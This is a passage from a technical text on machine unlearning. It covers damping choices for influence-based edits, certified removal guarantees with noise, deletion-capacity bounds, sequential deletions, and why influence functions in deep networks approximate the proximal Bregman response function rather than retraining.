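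The rule requires choosing K instead of γ. Bui and colleagues set K to 5 for FashionMNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10 images, 80 for news articles and 400 for TOFU. They suggest starting with a guess and raising it if the method fails to converge. In a test that removed a FashionMNIST class over 60 rounds, accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for a range of K values. However, they estimated that the exact method needed a K of about 70 for a valid upper limit in that test, well above the 5 in their main experiment. Networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have a corner at zero, may have no valid K, in which case the guarantee no longer holds and choosing K is only another way to set the damping.

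The exact method took 6,355 seconds on this small network, compared with 61 for retraining. Finding γ accounted for little of this time, since the Newton step with fixed damping took 6,229 seconds. Both methods have to form the full Hessian and factorize or invert it. A stochastic version took only 36 seconds, but it is a short optimization run rather than a one-step edit, because it makes 20 successive updates on fresh batches, each with five inner iterations.

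For linear models with convex losses, *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) avoids the search by using the length of the gradient, which is known before the step. It multiplies XᵀX by that length and by a constant that depends on the loss, then adds the result to the Hessian. This added term is largest in directions where the features vary most. It shrinks as repeated steps approach the retrained model, so the damping doesn't change the final answer. A developer who stops after one step doesn't get the full benefit.

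### Comparing the rules

The next table applies several rules to the same two directions.

| Rule | γ | Steep step | Flat step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed small value | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| One tenth of the mean eigenvalue | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.02 |
| Pseudo-inverse | none | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pseudo-inverse, ignoring eigenvalues below 0.01 | none | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cubic rule, K = 1 | 0.08 | 0.099 | 0.12 |

A small fixed damping value can prevent numerical failure but still allow an unsafely large step. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a default of 10⁻⁸ for K-FAC, only to keep the inversion stable. In a direction with zero curvature, that damping would multiply the gradient by 100 million.

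Setting γ to a fraction of the mean eigenvalue adapts the damping to the scale of the problem. The mean is easy to compute because it equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries divided by the number of weights. *Fast Deep Hedging with Second-Order Optimization* (2024) uses a version of this rule to train networks for financial hedging, blending each block of the curvature matrix with a multiple of the identity that has the same mean eigenvalue. Setting γ separately for each block matters when their curvatures differ. A shared γ of 0.1 barely affects a layer with curvatures around 10, but it cuts the step in a layer with curvatures around 0.01 to an eleventh of its undamped size. However, a few very large eigenvalues can dominate the mean, and then setting γ to even a tenth of it suppresses the step in most other directions.

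The pseudo-inverse ignores directions with exactly zero curvature and inverts all the others, so an eigenvalue of 0.000001 still turns a gradient of 0.01 into a step of 10,000. A cutoff like the one Hong and colleagues used prevents this by discarding directions with small eigenvalues. But it removes none of the forget set's influence in those directions, and a tiny change in an eigenvalue near the cutoff can determine whether the edit moves the parameters far in that direction or not at all.

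To choose γ by validation, one tries several values and keeps the one with the best score. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that the linear datamodelling score often has a single peak as γ varies, which makes the search easier. Computing that score requires retraining many models, so the paper proposes a substitute that requires no retraining. Both scores are designed for ranking examples, not for setting the length of an edit.

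Comparing edited models with retrained ones is a sounder way to choose the damping γ than relying on test accuracy or forget-set accuracy alone. The developer picks a few trial forget sets that resemble the expected requests, retrains without each of them, and chooses the γ whose edits come closest to the retrained models. This takes some retraining at the start, but the developer can reuse the result for similar requests. Test accuracy alone favours very heavy damping whenever the unedited model is more accurate than the retrained one, because heavy damping leaves the model almost unchanged. Selecting only for low accuracy on the forget set favours very light damping, because an edit that ruins the whole model also lowers that accuracy.

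Once the eigenvectors are available, as with EK-FAC, trying many values of γ takes little compute, because each new value changes only the numbers that divide the gradient's components along those eigenvectors. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA generally need a new solve for each value. For a large network, a fraction of each layer's mean eigenvalue is a reasonable starting point for the search, but only a comparison with retrained models can show whether the resulting update removes enough of the forgotten data's influence.

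### Why published values don't transfer

Published values of γ depend on whether the loss is averaged or summed over examples. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* reports damping for averaged losses and warns that related work uses summed ones. With 50,000 examples, γ = 0.001 on an averaged loss is equivalent to γ = 50 on a summed one, so using 0.001 with a summed loss would leave the edit almost undamped.

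Stopping LiSSA early also adds damping, about 0.1 in the earlier example with α = 0.01 and 1,000 terms. If a paper reports γ = 0.001 with those settings, the effective damping is about a hundred times the reported value, and an exact solver using the reported γ would take much longer steps in flat directions than LiSSA did.

The curvature matrix and the size of the forget set matter too. Bae and colleagues also used γ = 0.001 on an averaged loss, for networks ranging from small classifiers to a language model, and their influence estimates did not become extremely large. But they used the Gauss-Newton matrix and removed one example at a time. If that example has a gradient of length 1 and the training set has 6,000 examples, the step's length is at most 1/(6,000 × 0.001), or about 0.17. Bui and colleagues used the Hessian itself, which can have negative eigenvalues, and removed at least 6,000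 images at once.

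## Releasing the edited model with a guarantee, once and repeatedly

Weights very close to the retrained ones can still reveal that an example was deleted if it was the only one with a certain feature. In a linear regression by Guo and colleagues, this is true of every example, because example i has the value 1 for feature i, 0 for every other feature, and the target i.

Suppose the loss has a fixed penalty of strength 9. The fifth weight is then 5/10 = 0.5 in the full-data model. If the developer deletes the fifth example, retraining gives 0, but the influence step gives 0.05 because the example has a leverage of 0.1. An observer who sees 0.05 instead of 0 knows that the fifth example was in the training set. If the observer also knows the penalty, they can multiply 0.05 by 100 to recover the deleted target, 5. The Newton step would give exactly 0 in this regression because the loss is quadratic,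 but in logistic regression it leaves an error that can be just as revealing. Certified removal uses random noise to hide such errors.

### The guarantee and its relation to differential privacy

The two inequalities of (ε, δ)-certified removal limit how far the probability of any outcome can differ between editing and retraining. They must hold for every possible training set and every example in it, so good average performance isn't enough. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an observer who initially considers editing and retraining equally likely can never become more than 73 per cent sure of either.

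Differential privacy, the older idea behind this definition, puts the same kind of limit on training itself by requiring that the distribution of trained models hardly change when one training example changes. A differentially private model needs no edit after a deletion request, because an observer can barely tell whether the example was used in training.

Differential privacy therefore implies certified removal, but the reverse is false. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It isn't differentially private, yet deleting a stored example gives exactly the classifier that retraining without it would produce. Differential privacy has to protect every example in advance, and Guo and colleagues note that this usually reduces accuracy a lot. Removal is easier because the example to delete is known.

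### Noise in the training loss

After a Newton step, the gradient residual depends on the removed example, and its direction may reveal something about that example. Guo and colleagues mask it with noise that they add before training. They draw a random vector b, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and minimise

L(w) + b·w

instead of L(w). The extra term tilts the loss in a random direction and shifts its minimum.

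Let u be the gradient of the tilted retain-set loss that remains at the edited weights. Replacing b with b − u would make this gradient zero, so exact retraining would have produced the same weights if it had drawn b − u instead of b. When u is small compared with σ, the two draws are almost equally likely, so an observer can learn little from the released weights about which procedure produced them.

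If the residual is at most β long, the guarantee holds for

σ = cβ/ε, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39. At ε = 1, the noise in each entry needs a standard deviation 4.39 times the residual bound, and at ε = 0.1 it needs 43.9 times. A stricter δ requires much less additional noise than a stricter ε, since lowering δ to 0.000001 raises c only to 5.33.

The earlier classifier, with λ = 0.01 and about 60,000 examples, had a worst-case residual bound of 0.17, which gives σ ≈ 0.73 at ε = 1. The curvature of its loss is at least 600 in every direction, so the tilt changes the model's scores by about 0.0012 or less for features of length at most 1. Allowing for 100 separate removals multiplies the residual bound and the noise by 100, so the scores change by up to about 0.12, enough to move a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.53.

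Guo and colleagues also give a version with δ = 0, which draws b from a distribution whose density falls off as exp(−ε‖b‖/β). The average length of b is then dβ/ε, compared with about c√d·β/ε for Gaussian noise. With 10,000 weights, these lengths are 10,000β/ε and about 440β/ε.

The full procedure treats the noise as a budget:

1. Choose σ, draw b and train the model. The total residual may then grow to at most σε/c.
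2. For each request, compute the Newton step and the data-dependent bound on the residual it adds.
3. Add this bound to a running total. If the total is within the budget, apply the step.
4. Otherwise, retrain from scratch on the remaining data with a new b, and reset the total to zero.

A model trained without the random term has no budget, so this mechanism can't certify a removal from it.

### What the budget buys

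Guo and colleagues tested the mechanism on four classification tasks.

| Task | Retraining | One removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s (MNIST) | 15.6 s | 0.04 s | 390 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 124 s | 0.48 s | 258 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 61.5 s | 0.07 s | 879 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.5 hours | 0.27 s | 20,000 |

On the digits, stronger weight decay and more noise each allowed more removals but lowered accuracy. For the same budget, the data-dependent bound allowed several orders of magnitude more removals than the worst-case bound.

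The scene task had one million photographs in ten categories. A network trained on other, public images extracted features from each photograph, and the mechanism applied only to the linear classifiers trained on those features. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a model that supported more than 10,000 removals had a test accuracy of 83.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for an ordinary model. This loss of accuracy occurs at training time, even if nobody requests a deletion.

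Batching the requests is a serious alternative at these speeds. About 258 removals take as much computing time as one retraining, so a company that collected 258 requests and then retrained would use no more of it and would keep its 88.6 per cent. The certified edit is more attractive when each request must be handled promptly.

Using public features also limits what the guarantee covers. If a deleted photograph had helped to train the feature network, its influence there would remain. For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues therefore trained the feature network with differential privacy and used certified removal for the final layer. The ε values of the two parts add up, as do the δ values. At a total ε of about 0.1, with support for ten removals, this combination reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The ratio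 of 20,000 in the table is so large because retraining in this case includes the feature network.

### Noise at release

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, add the noise to the weights after the edit instead of to the training loss. Their method trains the model normally and stores the Hessian. When a request for m examples arrives, it subtracts those examples' curvature from the Hessian, takes a Newton step, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

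σ = (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ = 2ML²m²/(λ³n²).

Δ is an upper bound on the distance between the Newton edit and the retrained weights. The bound holds if each example's loss has a gradient of length at most L, a Hessian that changes by at most M per unit of distance, and a curvature of at least λ in every direction. For δ = 0.0001, the square root in the formula is about 4.34. At ε = 1, noise that hides the gap of 0.05 left by the influence step in the opening example would need a standard deviation of 0.22, almost half the original weight of 0.5.

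The definition also changes slightly, and now compares the released model with a retrained model put through the same release procedure, including the noise, so training itself doesn't have to be random.

Because Δ grows with m², doubling the batch size quadruples the noise required. With L = 2, M = 1/4, λ = 0.01 and n = 60,000, removing one example at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0024 per weight. Removing 100 examples at once requires a standard deviation of 24, which would ruin the classifier.

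Storing the Hessian takes d² numbers, or one million for a model with 1,000 weights, regardless of the size of the dataset. The developer then needs only the examples to be deleted, not the rest of the training data. Without the Hessian or a similar record, the developer can't tell what retraining would produce. Suppose a model's only weight is a mean of 4, and someone asks to delete a measurement of 10. If there were four measurements, the new mean should be 2. If there were eight, it should be about 3.14. The weight and the deleted example are the same in both cases, so the developer needs the curvature, which here equals the number of measurements, to tell them apart. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, use this kind of ambiguity to derive lower bounds on the error of any method that receives only the model and the forget set. They conclude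 that models designed for such deletion may have to retain more information about their training data than ordinarily trained models do.

A developer who has neither the data nor the Hessian can estimate the curvature from similar data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, adding more noise the more the substitute data differ from the original. They measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The error bound gains a term proportional to this distance times m/n, while the original term is proportional to m²/n². With one deletion from 60,000 examples, a mismatch of 0.1 and all other constants around 1, the new term is about 6,000 times the old one. The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows the mismatch,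 but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the model and the substitute data, which weakens the guarantee.

### Deletion capacity

Adding enough noise makes it possible to certify almost any edit, even a very poor one, so a guarantee means little without a measure of accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues define a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of examples it can remove, at a given ε and δ, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses which examples to remove.

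Exact retraining can also handle only a limited number of deletions before the model loses too much accuracy. Suppose a model estimates the probability of heads from 1,000 coin flips, 500 of them heads, and its loss is squared error. If an adversary deletes 167 heads, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the extra loss reaches 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can remove more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay accurate, even if it can read all the remaining data.

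For the noisy Newton step, the capacity grows at least as fast as n/d^¼. Noise in d weights has a length of about √d·σ, and σ is proportional to m²/n², so the noise stays below a fixed length while m is below about n/d^¼. A method based on differential privacy doesn't use the forget set, so its noise has to hide the whole effect of removing any m examples. That effect is proportional to m/n, which gives a capacity of about n/√d. With a million examples and 10,000 weights, the two capacities are about 100,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for methods based on differential privacy.

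Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) reanalyse the noisy Newton step in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* and find that it does much better than the 2021 bound suggested. The 2021 analysis bounds the extra loss by an amount proportional to the distance the weights move. But the loss on new data is nearly flat near the best weights, so the extra loss grows with the square of that distance. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses n = 1,000,000, d = 10,000, m = 10,000 and ε = 1.

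| Method | Bound on extra loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.0001 |
| Newton step, 2021 analysis | m/n + √d·m²/(εn²) | 0.02 |
| Newton step, 2026 analysis | 1/n + (m/n)² + d·m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0002 |
| Newton step with δ = 0, 2026 analysis | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²·m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 1 |

The new analysis lowers the bound by a factor of 100 in this example. It doesn't change how the deletion capacity grows, because keeping d·m⁴/n⁴ below a fixed target still requires m to be below about n/d^¼. It also shows that while m is below about εn/√d, the noise term is smaller than (m/n)², so the noisy Newton step has the same order of extra loss as retraining. The last row shows how much requiring δ = 0 increases the bound in a model with many weights.

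Regehr and colleagues also prove a limit for every certified method with δ up to 1/5. The extra loss in the worst case is at least of order

1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

Unless ε is larger than about d, the exponential factor is close to a constant, so no method can do much better than retraining. When ε is much larger than d, there is a method that beats retraining by usually releasing a model close to the original full-data one. When the same method runs on the retained data with nothing to delete, it occasionally releases a model from a wide region around the retrained weights. That region contains every possible full-data model, so this small chance is enough to satisfy the inequalities when ε is very large. With ten weights and ε = 50, one outcome may be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under editing as under retraining. A certificate with such a large ε provides almost no protection for the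 deleted data.

### As many weights as examples

The formula n/d^¼ treats L, M and λ as constants that don't depend on the size of the model. Under that assumption, it suggests that a model could have as many weights as training examples and still support many deletions. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, point out that such worst-case constants can be enormous or even infinite when d is comparable to n. They instead prove a guarantee for convex models with Gaussian features that holds for nearly all datasets drawn from a given distribution.

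In this setting, one Newton step with the noise Zou and colleagues use is not enough even for a single deletion. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the step ends about 1/√n from the retrained weights. Their noise follows the distribution for δ = 0, so the noise vector has length about d/(ε√n). A new example's feature vector has length about 1 and a random direction, so the noise changes the example's score by about 1/√d times the noise vector's length, or √d/(ε√n). When d grows in proportion to n, this change stays the same size however much data the developer collects.

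A second step reduces the distance to about 1/n. The change in the score is then about √d/(εn), which shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 weights, the change is about 0.01/ε, compared with 1/ε after one step. In a test by Zou and colleagues, the noise needed after one step badly distorted the predictions, and taking a second step made the required noise much smaller.

Larger batches can need more steps. For m deletions, the theory calls for more than

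1 + log₂[(1 + a)/(1 − 3a)]

steps, where a = log(m + 1)/log n, and it requires m to be much smaller than the cube root of n. With a million examples, the formula gives two steps for one deletion and three for nine. These are asymptotic results that say little about the exact number of steps for a given dataset.

Whether one step fails depends on the noise distribution. Gaussian noise has a length of about c√d/(ε√n) after one step, so it changes the score of a new example by only about c/(ε√n), which shrinks as n grows. A developer who accepts a small positive δ can therefore expect one step to be enough for one deletion.

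### When requests keep arriving

A second removal request starts from weights that already contain an error from the first edit. In Guo and colleagues' mechanism, the worst-case residual grows in proportion to the number of removals because each step uses only the gradient of the removed examples. The step doesn't correct the retain-set residual left by earlier edits, and it adds an error of its own. A Newton step based on the whole retain-set gradient would also remove most of the earlier residual, just as it would correct for incomplete training.

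Sekhari and colleagues analyse only a single batch of deletions and leave handling a stream of requests as an open problem. Suriyakumar and Wilson give guarantees for their influence-based edits on such streams, including one on deletion capacity.

In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) take Newton steps with the full retain-set gradient, computing each step by conjugate gradient. They study convex models in which the number of weights is a fixed fraction of the number of examples. The developer can delete a fixed fraction of the data, one example at a time, and after each deletion adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights and publishes the result.

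The number of steps per deletion depends partly on what the developer may keep between requests. Under what Shang and colleagues call partial unlearning, the developer keeps a hidden, noise-free copy of the model and starts the next edit from it. Under perfect unlearning, the developer discards that copy and starts from the published, noisy model. In both cases, the developer can still use the remaining training data.

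It also depends on what an observer may see. A pointwise guarantee covers each published model separately. An observer who collects many releases can average out some of the noise, and a pathwise guarantee accounts for this by covering the whole sequence. The table gives the number of steps that suffice for each combination, leaving out logarithms and treating ε and δ as constants.

| Starting point for the next edit | Guarantee | Newton steps | Error before noise | Noise per weight |
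|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden clean model | each release | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Hidden clean model | whole sequence | 2 | 1/n | √T/n |
| Published noisy model | each release | 2 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Published noisy model | whole sequence | 3 | 1/n | √T/n |

When the clean model is hidden and the guarantees are separate, one step reduces the error to about 1/√n, and noise of that size does little damage to predictions. This agrees with the Gaussian noise calculation above. Each new step also corrects most of the inherited error, so the error stays at this level instead of growing with every deletion.

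Certifying the whole sequence of T releases requires √T times as much noise as certifying one. If T is proportional to the dataset size n, a one-step error of 1/√n requires noise that doesn't shrink as n grows. A second step reduces the error to about 1/n and the noise to √T/n, which shrinks as n grows.

If the developer keeps only the published model, the noise from one release becomes part of the starting error for the next edit. Shang and colleagues limit this feedback by requiring an error of 1/n even when they certify each release separately, which takes two steps. To certify the sequence as well, the developer has to publish noisier models, so each edit starts with a larger error and can need a third step.

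Shang and colleagues prove that, in the three cases that use more than one step, the number of steps can't be reduced in general. With their noise levels and error targets, some models almost certainly need the full two or three steps for at least one deletion in a long series.

Even the pathwise guarantee is defined by comparison with retraining, so it permits any leak that retraining would cause. Suppose a company publishes the mean of the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, then deletes the 10 and publishes the new mean, 2. Anyone who knows the number of measurements can compute the deleted one as 4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10. Both releases are exact, so no improvement to the edit would prevent this. Noise in the releases makes the calculation less precise, but a certificate for the edit doesn't guarantee that the calculation will fail.

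### A series of 300 deletions

After each Newton step, the program uses the gradient residual to bound the distance to the retrained weights. If this bound is still too large after the permitted number of steps, a recovery procedure runs gradient descent until the bound is small enough. According to the theorems, recovery will rarely be needed.

Shang and colleagues tested the strictest setting with logistic regressions on 1,200 simulated examples with 300 features. The features varied much more in some directions than in others, which makes the optimization hard. In each of ten runs, they deleted 300 examples, a quarter of the data, one after another and kept no hidden model, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. All 3,000 deletions reached the required accuracy, but 14 of them (about 0.5 per cent) needed the recovery procedure because three Newton steps were not enough.

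For comparison, they ran gradient descent from each previous release until it reached the same accuracy. With the pathwise noise, this took 125 to 132 times as many arithmetic operations as the Newton method, even with the recovery work included. Both methods retrain from a warm start, because an edit that takes up to three Newton steps, checks for convergence and continues if necessary is also warm-start retraining, with a better optimizer.

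Another experiment, on features with equal variance, tracked the error within each edit. At the 300th deletion under the pathwise guarantee, the starting model was on average 2.79 from the retrained weights. The noise formula gives a typical noise length of 2.63, so most of this distance came from the previous release's noise. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 0.116. The final distance was about 0.00002, far below the permitted 1/1,200, which is all that the check after each step guarantees.

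Shang and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset from 600 to 4,800 examples, setting the number of features and the number of deletions each to a quarter of that size. For each run they recorded the largest extra loss on new data at any point in the series. Each doubling of the dataset lowered the average of these maximums by about 63 per cent with the pointwise noise and 48 per cent with the pathwise noise. Exact retraining with the same noise gave very similar losses, which suggests that the noise caused most of the lost accuracy and the edits caused very little.

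The proofs require a convex loss, Gaussian features and a list of deletions fixed in advance, so they don't cover deletion requests that someone chooses after studying a published model.

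## What the edit approximates in a neural network

The guarantees so far rely on a convex loss, for which the edit approximates the same minimum that retraining finds. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before it reaches one. The formula still gives an edit, but the edited model may be close to something other than the retrained model.

### Poor predictions in deep networks

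Koh and Liang (2017) reported that influence estimates agreed well with retraining for a convolutional network of about 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this holds for larger networks. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the old weights, and compared the change in a test example's loss with the estimated change.

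One set of experiments used small networks trained on measurements of iris flowers, for which the exact Hessian could be computed. For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact Hessian with a stochastic estimate made little difference, so errors in the inversion were not the main cause of the low correlations.

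The next table gives rank correlations for larger networks trained with weight decay, over the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. The first figure in each pair is for the test image with the highest loss, and the second is for one with median loss.

| Network | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 / 0.82 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.46 |
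| VGG13 | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.09 |

Weight decay did not always help. Without it, the ResNet-18 correlation for the high-loss photograph rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The reference was also unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. A low correlation can therefore mean that the estimates are wrong, that the retrained models are noisy, or both. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because they thought the reason for the fragility was still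 unclear.

### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues looked for the cause by building a series of models that leads from the retrained model to the edited one. Each model differs from the one before it by a single change, so the distance between the two measures the effect of that change.

1. The warm-start gap is the distance between cold-start retraining, which begins from an initialization, and warm-start retraining, which begins from the full-data weights w.
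2. The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty, (γ/2)‖v − w‖² for new weights v, to the warm-start objective.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that w already minimises, which takes out the effect of finishing the training.
4. The linearization error comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in the weights, and the loss as quadratic in the outputs.
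5. The solver error is the remaining error in the inverse-curvature product.

A linear model with two weights shows how large the warm-start gap can be. Suppose the model's prediction is the first weight for the retained example, whose target is 1, and the second weight for the forget example, whose target is 5. Training on both from (0, 0) gives (1, 5). Cold-start retraining gives (1, 0), because no remaining example affects the second weight. Warm-start retraining begins at (1, 5), where the retained example already fits perfectly, so the weights don't change. The influence step doesn't change them either, because the forget example also fits perfectly and its gradient is zero.

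Networks with more weights than training examples have many directions like this one. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point, so the starting weights determine its final position in every direction that the retained data do not constrain.

Choices that seem to be solver details can also change what the edit approximates. Koh and Liang found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradient, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the different damping that Koh and Liang's software used for the two solvers.

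### The proximal Bregman response function

The third model in the chain after cold-start retraining is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let fᵢ(v) be the network's output on example i with weights v, and let ℓᵢ be the loss on that example as a function of the output. The PBRF is the v that minimises

Σ Dᵢ(fᵢ(v), fᵢ(w)) − L_F(v) + (γ/2)‖v − w‖².

The sum runs over all the training examples, including the forget set, L_F is the forget-set loss, and

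Dᵢ(y, y′) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y′) − ∇ℓᵢ(y′)·(y − y′).

This quantity, the Bregman divergence, is the gap between the loss at y and a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from y′. For a convex ℓᵢ it is never negative, and it is zero when y = y′. For squared error it equals ½(y − y′)². The first term of the objective therefore penalises any change in the old model's predictions, including the wrong ones. For squared error and cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training on those predictions instead of the real labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on the forget set, and the third is the damping penalty. If the forget set is empty, the minimum is w, even if training stopped early.

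For a small change s in the weights, output i changes by about Jᵢs and the divergence is about ½(Jᵢs)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢs), with Jᵢ and Cᵢ as in the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Summed over the examples, this is ½ sᵀGs. The forget-set loss changes by about g_F·s, so apart from a constant the objective becomes

½ sᵀGs − g_F·s + (γ/2)‖s‖².

The objective's slope is zero at s = (G + γI)⁻¹g_F, which is the damped influence step with G in place of H. *Steering by Influence* notes that this formula gives the exact influence for the objective. It becomes an approximation when the forget set's weight drops to zero instead of by a tiny amount.

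Suppose training on the four measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at w = 5, and there is no damping. The slope of the PBRF objective is 4(v − 5) − (v − 10), which is zero at v ≈ 3.33. The influence step gives 3.75, and retraining to convergence gives 2. The edit therefore misses the PBRF by 0.42 and the retrained model by 1.75. The distance from 3.33 to 2 is the part of the Newton step that came from finishing the training.

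### The size of each gap

To measure the gaps, Bae and colleagues trained a network on all the data and then removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. Cold-start retraining began from the full-data model's initialization, followed the same batch order for the original number of epochs, and then ran for half as many epochs again. The other retrained models started from the full-data model's trained weights and ran only for the extra epochs. The table gives the average distance between neighbouring models' outputs on the training set. The outputs have different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

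| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
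| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three gaps account for most of the mismatch in every network, though individual values don't always fit the pattern. For AlexNet on MNIST, the proximity gap was only 0.001, smaller than the solver error of 0.013, and the transformer's linearization error was about a sixth of its proximity gap. Successive changes can partly cancel, so the sum of a row is an upper limit on the total distance between the edited and retrained models.

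Across five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates also had a much higher rank correlation with the PBRF (0.52 to 0.99) than with cold-start retraining (−0.08 to 0.12). Removing one random example barely changes a network, though, so noise in the retrained models probably lowers the correlation with retraining.

In another experiment, Bae and colleagues tested the effect of unfinished training. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference between the results. Across four datasets, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.75 with the influence estimates, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary warm-start retraining. Subtracting the effect of the extra training therefore restored much of the agreement.

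They also varied settings other than the damping, using the same two-layer network on a tenth of MNIST. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall mismatch. Wider networks had smaller linearization errors because their outputs are closer to linear in the weights. Depth had no clear effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found.

The number of removed examples matters most for unlearning. When Bae and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. The near-zero linearization errors in the table come from removing single examples, so they don't show that the approximation would be as accurate for a large deletion. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses the PBRF as the target for removing groups, and points out that the usual sum of influences hides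 differences between members of a group.

### Explaining predictions and deleting data

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and that they accurately estimate a different quantity. This quantity may be more useful for explaining predictions. Someone who wants to know why a network misread an image is looking for the effect of particular training examples, separate from any change caused by longer training. The estimates also work well for finding labelling errors. When Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a digit dataset and ranked the images by each one's estimated influence on its own loss, checking the top 20 per cent uncovered more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. However, *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on how to interpret influence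 functions in networks.

A deletion request calls for the retrained model, which the PBRF can approximate poorly. The PBRF's targets are predictions from a model trained on the forget set. If the forget set distorted the prediction for a retained example, the PBRF penalises correcting that prediction. In the model with two weights, the PBRF with any damping leaves the second weight at 5, while cold-start retraining gives 0. An edit could match the PBRF perfectly and still keep everything the network learned from the forget example.

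The non-convergence gap is less damaging to unlearning than it appears from the table. The cold-start and warm-start models in the experiment were trained for 1.5 times as many epochs as the full-data model. A company that retrains after a deletion would normally repeat its original schedule, without the extra epochs. The influence step also omits the effect of that extra training, which brings its result closer to the company's retrained model. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the warm-start gap, which was the largest or nearly the largest for most of the networks in the table.

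### Differentiating through the training run

If the edit fails because it ignores how training reached w, a method that accounts for the training run should predict the result of retraining better. Unrolled differentiation does this by treating the whole run as one calculation and differentiating the final parameters with respect to the weight given to a training example.

Suppose gradient descent runs for T steps with learning rate η, and the removed example's gradient component stays at g throughout. In a direction with curvature σ, removing the example shifts the final weights by

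g[1 − (1 − ησ)^T]/σ.

This is the factor from the truncated LiSSA series, with η in place of α and T in place of J. Stopping LiSSA early made the edit too short, but here the undamped influence step is too long because the retrained model also gets only T steps. Damping of about 1/(ηT) roughly reproduces the effect of this limit, so some damping can bring the edit closer to a retrained model that stops early.

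*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the same point about low-curvature directions. Unrolling can also account for the learning-rate schedule and when an example appeared in training. Following every step takes a lot of computation, so the SOURCE algorithm divides the run into a few segments. Wang and colleagues explain that SOURCE assumes the gradients and Gauss-Newton matrices within a segment are independent and have fixed statistics.

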